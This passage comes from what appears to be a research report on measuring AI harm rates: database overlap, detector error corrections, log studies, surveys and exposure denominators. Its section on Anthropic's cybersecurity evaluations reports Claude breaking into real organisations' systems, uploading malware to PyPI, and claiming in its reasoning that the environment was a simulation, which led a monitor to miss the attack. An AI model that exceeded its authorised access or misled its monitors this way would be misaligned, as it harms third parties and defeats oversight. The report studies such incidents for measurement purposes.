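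The team's matching rules would still need some changes for an overlap study. Software first linked entries that cited the same article or shared an ID number. It then compared similarly worded entries dated within 45 days of each other, and a language model decided which ones described the same incident. The model had to keep entries separate when in doubt, because a wrong merger would erase an incident. This rule suits a catalogue, but it makes missed matches more likely, and missed matches inflate a capture-recapture estimate. For some pairs, the team also ran two further checks when the model found a match, but not when it found none. An overlap study would need to check both kinds of decision.

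Other merged collections are less useful for this purpose:

- Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, pooled 9,705 entries from the same three databases without removing duplicates between them, so one incident could count three times.
- Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 incidents involving children and excluded duplicates. They list 1,143 under the OECD monitor, 141 under AIAAIC and 47 under the AI Incident Database. Each incident appears under only one database, so these figures don't show how many were in two.
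- Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, found 499 incidents in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC combined. They left out the OECD monitor because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader.

Even a perfect count of the overlap would be hard to interpret, because the databases are not independent. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably share many of their sources. The two databases that people edit are also directly linked. In May 2024, Agarwal and Nene found that AIAAIC, which then held 905 incidents, had submitted 25 of the AI Incident Database's 657. Suppose the two had 60 other incidents in common. The formula would give a total of about 9,900 incidents without the 25 submissions in the overlap, and about 7,000 with them.

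Researchers could measure some of this dependence by comparing the articles each database cites for the same incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that the AI Incident Database stores each report's web address and publisher. If both databases cite the same article for most shared incidents, the overlap mainly reflects common sources. If they usually cite different articles from different outlets, the lists are closer to independent, although a dramatic event will still attract more outlets than a minor one.

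Different definitions of an incident push the estimate up. Suppose there are 1,000 harms, and list A holds 200 of them plus 100 near misses. List B holds 200 harms and excludes near misses. The expected overlap is 40, so the formula gives 300 × 200 ÷ 40 = 1,500. Removing the near misses first brings the estimate back to 1,000. False entries also push the estimate up, since an event that never happened is unlikely to be on both lists.

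The most serious limitation is that all three databases depend heavily on public reports, so harms that never become public, such as most unfair credit scores, have almost no chance of appearing in any of them. Comparing the databases could at best show how many publicly reported incidents their editors and software had missed. That would help the people who run them, but presenting the result as the hidden total of AI harm would be misleading.

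### Finding more independent lists

A better comparison would pair a news database with a list that doesn't depend on journalists. In Theodoro's live experiment, two similar logs tended to lose records at the same time. The interval estimated from those two logs alone contained the true number in 10 of 277 usable runs. Adding a record of the system's final state, from a different source, raised this to 269. For AI incidents, one list of a different kind would probably help more than several additional news databases.

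Complaints to consumer agencies are a reasonable candidate for an independent list, because people can complain without any press coverage. But as with the FBI's fraud complaints, victims may not mention AI. Court filings are often less independent than they look, because reporters find stories in lawsuits and the AI Incident Database accepts legal documents as sources.

Insurance claims may be more useful for financial losses and property damage. Policyholders have a reason to report a loss even if no newspaper would cover it, and insurers have a reason to check it. But insurers rarely publish individual claims, and many harms, such as an unfair refusal of a loan, are unlikely to lead to a claim.

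Company logs could include harms that no victim noticed. But they aren't fully independent of the news either. Companies that search their records because of a public case, such as the Hugging Face break-in, are more likely to find incidents that resemble it. Searching on a fixed schedule would reduce this dependence.

Analysts have to match individual cases across lists, so published totals are not enough for any of these sources. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of AI incidents, uses figures such as account bans and the number of notices that online platforms receive under EU law. These figures partly reflect how much a company spends on detection. Several users may also send notices about the same event, and the published figures don't link a platform's actions to particular notices. Analysts can't tell from these totals which cases are also in the AI Incident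 Database.

Self-driving cars are probably the best place to start. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions, and Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database. A study could match the Californian cases by date, place and company, and then use insurance claims to check how complete the mandatory reports are. It should estimate minor and serious crashes separately, because serious ones are more likely to be on every list.

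For most other AI harms, the overlap may be too small to support a useful estimate. If there were 100,000 harms and two independent lists each contained 1% of them, each list would have 1,000 entries, but only about ten would be on both. Chapman's formula would then give an interval of roughly 40,000 to 142,000, and five false matches would cut the simple estimate from 100,000 to 67,000. Useful estimates will require larger lists, with details such as a case number or an exact time so that analysts can match entries confidently.

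The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly. If it simply merges these submissions, and the court and regulatory records it plans to add, with the news reports, the monitor will become more complete but researchers will be unable to compare the sources. The OECD could avoid this by recording every source that reported an incident, including those whose reports arrive after the incident is already in the database.

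## Measuring incidents in company logs and user surveys

Comparing incident lists can't reveal harms that had no chance of appearing on any of them. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a population, such as everyone who used a chatbot in a given week, and then checking all of it, or a random sample, for the harm. If 30 people in a random sample of 10,000 suffered it, the rate is about 0.3%, whether or not any of them complained.

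A company's logs are usually the best place to look for harms that leave traces in a conversation. Researchers can ask people directly about other harms. The results of both methods depend on who is in the population studied and how often the method gives a wrong answer.

### OpenAI's figure for suicidal conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) used a check of this kind and reported that 0.15% of weekly users had a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. Mengesha and colleagues used the 0.15% in their national estimate.

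OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such signs look like and had outside mental health experts review its definitions. It then used a detection system to look for them in ordinary conversations. It called the result an initial analysis and warned that the result could change materially as its definitions and methods improved. The announcement doesn't give the number of conversations examined, the dates or the detector's error rates.

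The same announcement puts the share of *messages* with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent at 0.05%. This is lower than the 0.15% figure for users, even though the definition is broader, because one person can send hundreds of messages in a week and only a few may show any sign of distress. *ChatGPT*, an article on the German technology site heise, mistakenly gave 0.15% as a share of weekly conversations and calculated that this was 1.2 million conversations, but 1.2 million is the number of people. If each user had ten conversations a week, 0.15% of conversations would be 12 million.

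A weekly figure doesn't show how many people are affected in a year, either. The yearly share could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people show these signs every week, to 52 times that, or 7.8%, if different people do each week. OpenAI could measure the yearly share by following accounts over time.

The 0.15% figure also measures users' distress rather than harm by a chatbot, so counting AI incidents requires knowing how often the replies were bad. OpenAI's new model behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm. But OpenAI had picked difficult conversations, so multiplying 0.15% by the 9% failure rate would probably overstate the harm.

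The 0.15% excludes people who never say anything explicit. Others may reveal their intentions gradually over several chats, none of which looks alarming on its own. OpenAI has described separate work on recognising such patterns across conversations.

### Correcting for an imperfect detector

A detector can miss true cases and flag false ones. Its *sensitivity* is the share of true cases it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of non-cases it leaves alone. The share of users it flags is therefore:

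**flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)**

Prevalence is the share of users who are true cases. Rearranging the equation gives the correction:

**true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Suppose the true prevalence is 0.15%, the sensitivity is 90% and the specificity is 99.9%. These error rates are invented, and most detectors would do well to match them. Among a million users, the results would be:

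| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Other users | 999 | 997,501 | 998,500 |
| Total | 2,349 | 997,651 | 1,000,000 |

The detector wrongly flags only one in 1,000 of the users it should not flag, but these users so far outnumber the others that about four flags in ten are false. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing its system to a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

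The raw flagged share is 0.235%, more than half as high again as the true figure. The formula recovers the right answer:

**(0.235% + 99.9% − 100%) ÷ (90% + 99.9% − 100%) = 0.15%**

An analyst who mistakenly assumed a specificity of 99.8% would get an estimate of 0.04%, and one who assumed 99.95% would get 0.21%. At 99.7% the estimate is negative, which is impossible. Errors in the sensitivity change the estimate much less here. Using 80% instead of 90% raises it only from 0.15% to 0.17%.

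OpenAI's announcement doesn't make clear whether 0.15% is the raw flagged share or a corrected estimate. If it were the raw share from a detector with the error rates above, the true prevalence would be about 0.06%, or about 445,000 people a week instead of 1.2 million. But OpenAI may have set its detector to miss more cases and raise fewer false alarms, in which case the true number could be above 1.2 million.

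The error rates must also refer to the same unit as the result. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000 has a specificity of 99.999% for messages. But someone who sends 100 harmless messages a week has about a one in 1,000 chance of being wrongly flagged that week, so the specificity for users falls to about 99.9%, and lower for the heaviest users.

An easier way to remove false flags is to have people read a random sample of the flagged conversations. If they read 500 and judged 288 to be genuine, the genuine share would be about 58%, with a margin of error of roughly four percentage points. Multiplying the flagged share by 58% and dividing by the sensitivity gives about 0.15% again, and the analyst doesn't need to know the specificity.

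Human reviewers make mistakes too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that reviewers dismissed some accurate warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed only 71–77% of the time on whether a chatbot reply was desirable. A count of bad replies could therefore depend on which clinician rated them, just as the number of "severe" incidents in MIT's tracker could depend on the reviewer.

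Finding the missed cases takes more work. In the example, only about one unflagged user in 6,650 is a true case, so reviewers reading conversations at random would need to check tens of thousands of users to find a handful of cases. They could save time by oversampling conversations that the detector almost flagged and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. They would still miss people who talk about suicide in a way the detector doesn't recognise at all.

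### A study of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used logs to look for less visible harms. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs that Claude might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements with its own, or lead the user to act against their own values. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

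A cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a scale from "none" to "severe". For example, confirming a user's delusion about a government plot might count as a severe risk of distorted beliefs. The researchers used automated ratings and summaries to protect users' privacy.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
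|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorted beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user's beliefs were in fact distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that a user's moral judgements were in fact distorted | None found |

The first row describes what might happen to the user, so it isn't a count of incidents. The other rows are closer to a count because they rest on evidence in the conversation, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written for them. In one group of conversations, users had sent such messages and later said things like "it wasn't me".

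Public reports would probably miss most of these cases, because people rarely complain about a chatbot that agrees with them. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up ratings than average.

The 95% confidence interval for distorted beliefs is narrow, from 0.045% to 0.052%, because the sample is large. It allows for chance in the choice of conversations but not for errors by the models that rated them. The first model kept almost 90% of the conversations that had a moderate or severe rating on any measure. If it lost 10% of the severe cases in the top row, the true figure for that row would be about 0.084%.

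The check on the second model is harder to interpret. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale. A model could pass that test even if it rated every severe case as moderate, which could reduce the published number of severe cases to zero. For rare harms, readers need to know how well the model separates the top level from the one below.

Sharma and colleagues also applied their rates to a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day and estimated that about 76,000 of them would carry a severe risk of distorted beliefs. This estimate assumes that the chatbot's users resemble Claude's. About 40% of the Claude conversations were about software development, and fewer than 1% of those had a moderate or severe risk of any kind. The share was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A chatbot that people use mainly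 for companionship would probably have a much higher overall rate.

### What finding nothing can show

The study found no distorted moral judgements, but that doesn't mean the rate is zero. If a harm occurs in a share r of cases, the chance of seeing none among n random cases is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is about e⁻ʳⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when r × n is about 3. So after finding nothing, an analyst can say with 95% confidence that:

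**r < 3 ÷ n**

With 1.5 million conversations, the upper limit is two cases per million. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day could still have up to 200 cases a day.

This assumes that the check catches every case. If it catches only some, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (n × sensitivity), where sensitivity is the share of cases caught. Sharma and colleagues point out that a user who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to the conversation to say so. If only one in 100 affected users returned to report it, the limit would rise to 200 per million, or 20,000 cases a day.

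The same rule applies to tests of a detector. If a company runs its detector on 1,000 harmless conversations and gets no false flags, the true rate of false flags could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, specificity would be 99.7%, which would make the corrected estimate in the earlier example negative. The company would need a test many times larger to estimate a prevalence of 0.15% with any confidence.

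A finding of zero incidents is hard to use if nobody publishes the sample size. In August 2026, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, announced that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. That is reassuring, but depending on how many runs METR had scanned, it could mean that the rate is below one in 300 or below one in 300,000.

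### Anthropic's searches for break-ins

When OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

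The models were taking part in hacking exercises. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with the firm that built the exercises. In one incident, Claude attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. In another, it uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of code, and 15 real systems installed it. By the time Anthropic published its report, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

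In August, while preparing transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic found more runs with internet access that its first scan had left out. One contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic says it had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, but the search missed some. Even a careful reading of the original 141,006 transcripts could not have found the fourth incident, because that run was not among them.

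A search can miss incidents because they are not in the transcripts chosen for review or because the detector does not recognise them. If the chosen transcripts contain 75% of the incidents and the detector recognises 90% of those, the search finds about 68% of all incidents. A company that tests its detector and reports a sensitivity of 90% would be leaving out the incidents in transcripts it never chose.

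Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%). Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

That result says less about the detector's sensitivity than it may seem to. If the sensitivity is s, the chance of finding all four known incidents is s⁴. This chance is 5% when:

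**s = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47**

Finding all four known incidents shows, with 95% confidence, only that the search's sensitivity is above about 47%. A search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The 47% figure is generous because it depends on the four being independent and typical. All four happened in exercises built by the same partner, and Anthropic knew about them before it ran the wider search. Other kinds of incident might be much harder to find.

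Still, the search found nothing new, which is some evidence that few incidents remain undiscovered in the searched transcripts. If the sensitivity were only 50% and the transcripts contained ten more incidents that were equally easy to find, the chance of missing all ten would be about one in 1,000. The transcripts could plausibly contain a handful of undiscovered incidents, but not dozens of the same kind.

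Anthropic could test the search better by planting realistic fake incidents among the transcripts. If the search found all 29 fakes in a set, the lower limit for its sensitivity would rise to 90%. The fakes would need to vary, because a detector may be much better at catching some kinds of behaviour than others. Anthropic tried one of its existing monitors on three of the incidents, and the monitor would probably have missed the PyPI attack. Claude had claimed in its written reasoning that the environment was a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Claude's actions, compared with about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

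Dividing the four incidents by the 481 million transcripts wouldn't give a useful rate, since Claude had no opportunity to attack a real system in most of them. A better denominator would be the number of hacking exercises with an open internet connection. The incidents are also hard to count because one of them involved four separate runs against the same company, making seven runs in total.

The search covered only Anthropic's records. The total of four leaves out an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of a Claude model, and a similar incident on another customer's computers might not appear in Anthropic's logs either. Searches on this scale are also expensive, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that almost no other developer could run one.

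### Asking people about sexual deepfakes

Company logs are less useful when the harm happens outside the company's systems. Someone can make a sexual deepfake with software on their own computer and send it through a private chat, so no single company's records cover the whole event. Surveys can include these cases if the victims know about them.

Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (November 2026) reported on a survey led by Australia's RMIT University of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. Seven per cent had experienced at least one form of this abuse since turning 18. The rate was 10.2% for men and 3.8% for women, though women reported worse effects, including fear for their safety.

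The wording covers three events: someone used AI to create or alter an intimate image of the respondent without consent, shared such an image, or threatened to release one. A blackmailer who claims to have a deepfake may be bluffing, so the 7% can include people of whom no such image exists. Broader wording produces a much higher figure. In *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) asked more than 16,000 adults in ten countries about abuse involving any intimate images, with or without AI, and 22.6% had experienced it.

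The question also covers all of adult life, so 7% isn't a yearly rate. Respondents have to remember when the abuse happened and judge whether AI was involved, and they may not be able to tell an AI image from one edited by hand.

With 7,200 respondents, chance alone gives a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, but the choice of respondents may matter more. PsyPost describes what appears to be the same survey, for which a company called Sago recruited 7,231 people to answer online. People who sign up for online surveys may spend more time on the internet than others or rush through the questions.

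A few careless answers can distort survey results in the same way as a detector's false flags. Suppose every victim answered correctly, but 3% of the other respondents ticked "yes" by mistake. The true rate would then be about 4% instead of 7%. For women it would fall from 3.8% to 0.8%, and for men from 10.2% to 7.4%. If the error rate were instead 8% for men and 2% for women, the true rates would be 2.4% and 1.8%, and most of the difference between the sexes would disappear. Survey companies can check for such mistakes by including questions with an obvious correct answer and interviewing some of the people who said yes.

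By contrast, an audit of public material found more women affected than men. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) checked all 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union for links to deepfake pornography and found them for 138 women and nine men, or about one woman in 14 and one man in 500.

The two results can both be right. Politicians are much better known than most people, and people who make deepfakes of celebrities may mainly target women. The audit also looked for publicly available material, while the survey included private images and threats, which may affect more men. In a survey of Australian teenagers, boys were also more likely than girls to be targeted when AI was involved. A government could miss many male victims if it relied only on the audit, or underestimate the public abuse of prominent women if it relied only on the survey.

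The result of that teenage survey depends heavily on its wording. Xinhua's *Australian teens more likely to disclose online sexual harm to AI chatbots* (2026) reports that Adelaide University researchers surveyed almost 2,000 Australians aged 16 to 18. At least one in 25 had experienced AI-related sexual victimisation online before turning 18, or had a close friend who had, so several respondents could be describing the same victim. If each respondent knew about the experiences of about five close friends, and the cases were independent, a personal rate of only 0.7% would be enough to produce the 4%. If nobody knew about their friends' experiences, the personal rate would be 4%.

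The survey also measured where victims of online sexual abuse turned for help. It found that 18.7% had told an AI about the abuse, while 13.2% had gone to a teacher, doctor, counsellor, police officer or helpline. Chatbot companies may therefore hold accounts of abuse that no authority has received. Looking for these accounts could help measure the problem, but it would mean searching through some of teenagers' most private conversations.

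### Who chooses what gets measured

Outsiders need a company's permission to search its logs, so the company usually decides which harms to look for, how to define them and whether to publish the result. OpenAI published a figure for suicidal conversations, but outsiders can't tell which other figures, if any, it keeps private.

Differences in reporting also make comparisons between companies unreliable. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have more cases only because it published more detail. Ranking companies by such a list would make those that looked least for incidents appear safest. METR warns that companies may have missed, or chosen not to report, much more severe incidents.

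Selective publication doesn't make the published figures false, and some of them are embarrassing. Anthropic disclosed break-ins that the victims hadn't detected. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to a problem with the models' behaviour, but in September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in a biased way.

Outside audits are the usual answer to the objection, and some evidence suggests they work. Anthropic found the missing transcripts because it was preparing to share them with METR. It has since signed an agreement that gives METR wide access to transcripts and employees for at least eight weeks.

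How much an audit can prove depends on its terms, which have varied a lot. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. This kind of review can find weak arguments but cannot find incidents that the company left out of its report.

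Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the Hugging Face break-in, according to a METR summary reposted by beSpacific (2026). They looked mainly at one week in July, and their remit excluded earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's own investigation. Although they could test OpenAI's account of that week, they couldn't establish how many other incidents there had been.

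Even auditors with good access may be unable to show readers why they reached a conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns the pace of research rather than harm, omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had removed material, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

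An audit of incident rates could avoid some of this secrecy, because a rate reveals little about how a company builds its models. The auditor would choose and define the harm, draw a random sample from the complete logs, and have people check both the conversations a detector flagged and those it didn't. The auditor would need to publish only the sample size, the number of cases and the detector's error rates. To protect users, the auditor could work inside the company's systems and take out only totals.

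Surveys need less cooperation from companies but aren't always independent of them. RMIT University's *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* lists Google's Trust & Safety research team as a project partner, and Umbach works for Google. Researchers could combine the two methods by asking a random sample of chatbot users to complete a survey and share their chat histories. They could then find incidents in the histories that people had forgotten or never recognised as harmful, and learn from the survey what happened after the chats ended. People with the most to hide would be the least likely to take part, so researchers would need to report how many refused.

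## Dividing harm by use

Researchers who survey 7,000 people or scan a million conversations know how many they checked, so they can calculate a rate. An incident database contains only the harms. To turn its count into a rate, an analyst has to divide by the exposure, E, which must come from another source. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls this the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field.

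### What to divide by

Medicine is Santoro's hardest case. Software that looks for patients at risk can produce hundreds of outputs during one hospital stay, and doctors never see most of them. Suppose AI contributes to 12 harms at one hospital in a month.

| Denominator | Number in the month | Harms per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 600,000 | 0.02 |
| Decisions in which a clinician responded to the AI | 6,000 | 2 |
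| Patient stays in which an AI system was running | 2,000 | 6 |

These rates describe the same 12 harms, but one can change while the others don't. If the supplier makes the software recalculate every risk score twice as often, the rate per output halves but patients are no safer. Decisions are probably the best of the three denominators because they are when the AI could have changed the treatment, but most electronic health records don't mark them. Santoro also points out that even a well-measured rate wouldn't show that the AI caused the harm, because that would require a comparison with patients treated without the AI.

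Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants. That figure is easy to find, but it is the wrong measure of use in hiring. It can hardly rise any further, while the number of applicants the software rejects, which nobody collects, could double in a year.

Even when harm is divided by miles driven, the rate depends on which miles are counted, because robotaxis often drive empty. The robotaxi company Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million driverless miles up to June 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examined 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars that were, or might have been, serious enough to report to the police. In 31 of them, the car had nobody inside. Waymo doesn't publish how many of its miles are driven with a passenger, but if half of all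 the miles were also empty, the rate would be about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger. A city worried about traffic as a whole needs the first rate, while someone comparing ways to get home may prefer the second.

A rate can also change because the driving moves somewhere else. Waymo estimates that, in the areas where its cars operate, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A fleet of average human drivers that split its miles equally between the two cities would have a rate of 4.33. If it instead drove one quarter of its miles in San Francisco and three quarters in Phoenix, the rate would fall by 27% to 3.14 without any improvement in the driving.

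### A question in four parts

Mengesha and colleagues try to settle these choices before anyone looks at the data. Their analyst first writes a question with four components, loosely modelled on a format that doctors use for clinical questions. For chatbots and self-harm, the components are:

- Subject: conversations between US users and AI chatbots
- Opportunity: the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm
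- Risk event: the chatbot encourages these, or fails to discourage them
- Timeframe: a calendar year

The subject and opportunity together define the exposure, and the risk event defines the harm. Analysts can still ask different questions about the same problem, but readers can see which question each analyst asked. If a question is too narrow, a database search may return few full matches and many partial ones. For example, a search for teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help may return many cases involving adults or attempted suicides. Mengesha and colleagues treat a high ratio of partial to full matches as a reason to revise the question.

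The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available.

| Tier | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement by an authoritative source | Crash reports that companies must file |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined | One chatbot's user data applied to all chatbots |
| 3 | A plausible range from experts | A specialist's estimate of attempted attacks |
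| 4 | No estimate | Experts disagree, or their range exceeds a factor of 100 |

The less certain of the two estimates, harm or exposure, sets the confidence in the result.

The model uses recorded counts only as a lower bound, discarding any simulated total below the number on record. In the chatbot case this makes no difference, because the estimates are in the millions and the 2024 count was two. Mengesha and colleagues also programmed their search tool to report no trend from a database if either period has fewer than three full matches. By that rule the chatbot entries support no trend, yet the paper describes them as pointing in the same direction as the estimates.

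Finally, the analyst combines the trend in exposure with the trend in harm per unit of exposure.

| Class | Exposure | Harm per use | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Investigate urgently and consider regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Keep watching, since existing safeguards may be working |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protect the people still exposed |
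| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue the current approach |
| Unclassifiable | Either trend is flat or unclear | | Collect better data |

This table doesn't show total harm. If use triples and harm per use halves, total harm rises by 50%. If use triples and harm per use falls by 80%, total harm falls by 40%. Both cases are classed as Mitigating. Mengesha and colleagues warn about this and say the class should always appear next to the estimates behind it. The name "Mitigating" also suggests that safeguards lowered the rate, when the rate may have fallen because use spread to people or places at lower risk.

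### From estimates to a class

Each of the four estimates (harm and exposure, in two periods) comes with an *uncertainty factor*, u, which the analyst chooses. A factor of 2 means that the true value probably lies between half and twice the estimate. The model turns this into a *log-normal distribution*, in which being too high by a given factor is as likely as being too low by the same factor, and no value can be negative:

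**X = estimate × e^(σZ), where σ = ln(u) ÷ 1.96**

Z is a random number from the standard bell curve. Dividing by 1.96 puts 95% of the simulated values between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u. For an estimated exposure of 12 million and u = 1.5, that range is 8 million to 18 million.

A computer draws the four quantities many times, independently of one another, and calculates two trends for each draw. With E for exposure, N for total harm and r for harm per unit of exposure, they are:

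**Change in exposure: ΔE = ln(E₂ ÷ E₁)**

**Change in harm per use: Δr = ln(N₂ ÷ N₁) − ΔE**

A draw counts as Unclassifiable if either of its two trends is within 0.05 of zero (a change of about 5%). Each remaining draw falls into one of the four named classes, depending on the signs of its trends.

Mengesha and colleagues add one more step for cases in which the direction of a trend is in doubt. If exposure rose in 51% of draws and fell in 49%, nearly every draw would land in some class, although the analyst would know almost nothing about the direction. They therefore limit the combined weight of the four named classes to:

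**π = |P(E rises) − P(E falls)| × |P(r rises) − P(r falls)|**

P is the share of draws in which something happens. Each of the four classes gets a share of π proportional to how often it came up, and Unclassifiable gets the remainder. This makes the published weights more cautious than ordinary probabilities but harder to interpret.

### Chatbots and self-harm

For the chatbot question, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that Americans had about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024, and that chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million of them. For 2025, they estimate about 12 million conversations, with bad responses in about 4 million.

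| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations (E) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Bad responses (N) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Bad responses per conversation (r) | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Exposure rose and harm per use fell, so the class is Mitigating. With uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the published weights are 58.6% for Mitigating, 31.6% for Unclassifiable and 9.8% for Escalating.

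In the model, the chance that chatbots became safer per conversation is much higher than the 58.6% assigned to Mitigating. When the formulas are applied to the rounded estimates, harm per use falls in 82.3% of draws and rises in 13.6%, while exposure rises in nearly all of them. That makes π about 0.69, of which 0.59 goes to Mitigating. The rest of the gap comes from the extra step for doubtful trends.

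The estimates are the bigger problem. Mengesha and colleagues had no separate measurement of harm. They applied OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15% to the estimated number of American chatbot users in each month, then multiplied the resulting number of conversations by the share of bad responses in OpenAI's tests. When they divided harm by exposure, the number of conversations cancelled out, leaving the share of bad responses they had started with. The user numbers affect the rate only by determining how much each month counts in the average.

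The falling rate therefore depends on three figures for the share of bad responses: 60% from January 2024 to July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October to December. These figures come from OpenAI's tests of successive ChatGPT models on difficult conversations, so they probably overstate the share in ordinary use.

If the tests exaggerated by the same factor throughout, the trend would be unaffected. For example, if the true share of bad responses was always one tenth of the test result, harm would be 240,000 and 400,000, and the rate would still fall by 44%. But a model can improve a lot on difficult test cases while hardly changing on ordinary ones that it already handled well. OpenAI offers some evidence against this, estimating that the rate of responses that didn't meet its standards for suicide and self-harm fell by 65% after its updates.

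Another result in the same announcement suggests a smaller improvement than the 87% fall from 60% to 8%. Clinicians who compared responses to difficult self-harm conversations found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o, the default until August 2025. If the clinicians' figure is right and the whole improvement arrived in August, the share would have fallen from 60% to 29%. Assuming use grew steadily during 2025, the average share for that year would be about 43% instead of 33%. Using 43% in the calculation gives a weight of about 33% for Mitigating and 55% for Unclassifiable.

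The calculation is also uncertain because it assumes that other companies' chatbots improved exactly as ChatGPT did. If they handled a third of the conversations in 2025 and hadn't improved at all, the average share of bad responses would be about 42%. Most of the well-known suicide cases involve teenagers, and companion apps popular with teenagers, such as Character.AI, could follow a different trend. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing these apps separately.

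Another problem is that the simulation draws harm and exposure independently, although harm was estimated as a fraction of exposure. As a result, about 11% of the draws for 2024 have more bad responses than conversations in which a bad response could occur. Drawing exposure and the share of bad responses instead would reduce this problem. If the factor of 2 for harm already includes the uncertainty in exposure, the weight for Mitigating rises to about 80%.

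The model also treats errors in the two years as unrelated, but Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to totals because they expect steady errors to cancel out. Allowing for shared errors would make the result even more certain, but doubts about the tests reduce that certainty. A weight quoted to a tenth of a percentage point is far more precise than the evidence allows.

Annual totals hide something else. The same assumptions give these figures for single weeks:

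| | US chatbot users | Bad responses | Conversations with a bad response |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 34 million | 60% | 31,000 a week |
| July 2025 | about 165 million | 60% | about 150,000 a week |
| December 2025 | 243 million | 8% | 29,000 a week |

The figure for July assumes steady growth in users over 2025. On these numbers, weekly harm grew about fivefold and then fell back to where it began, even though seven times as many people were using chatbots. The annual comparison shows only that harm rose by 70%. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect changes within a period. Quarterly estimates would be better here if someone measured the share of bad responses in real conversations each quarter, using the same definitions. OpenAI says its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones.

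### Self-driving cars

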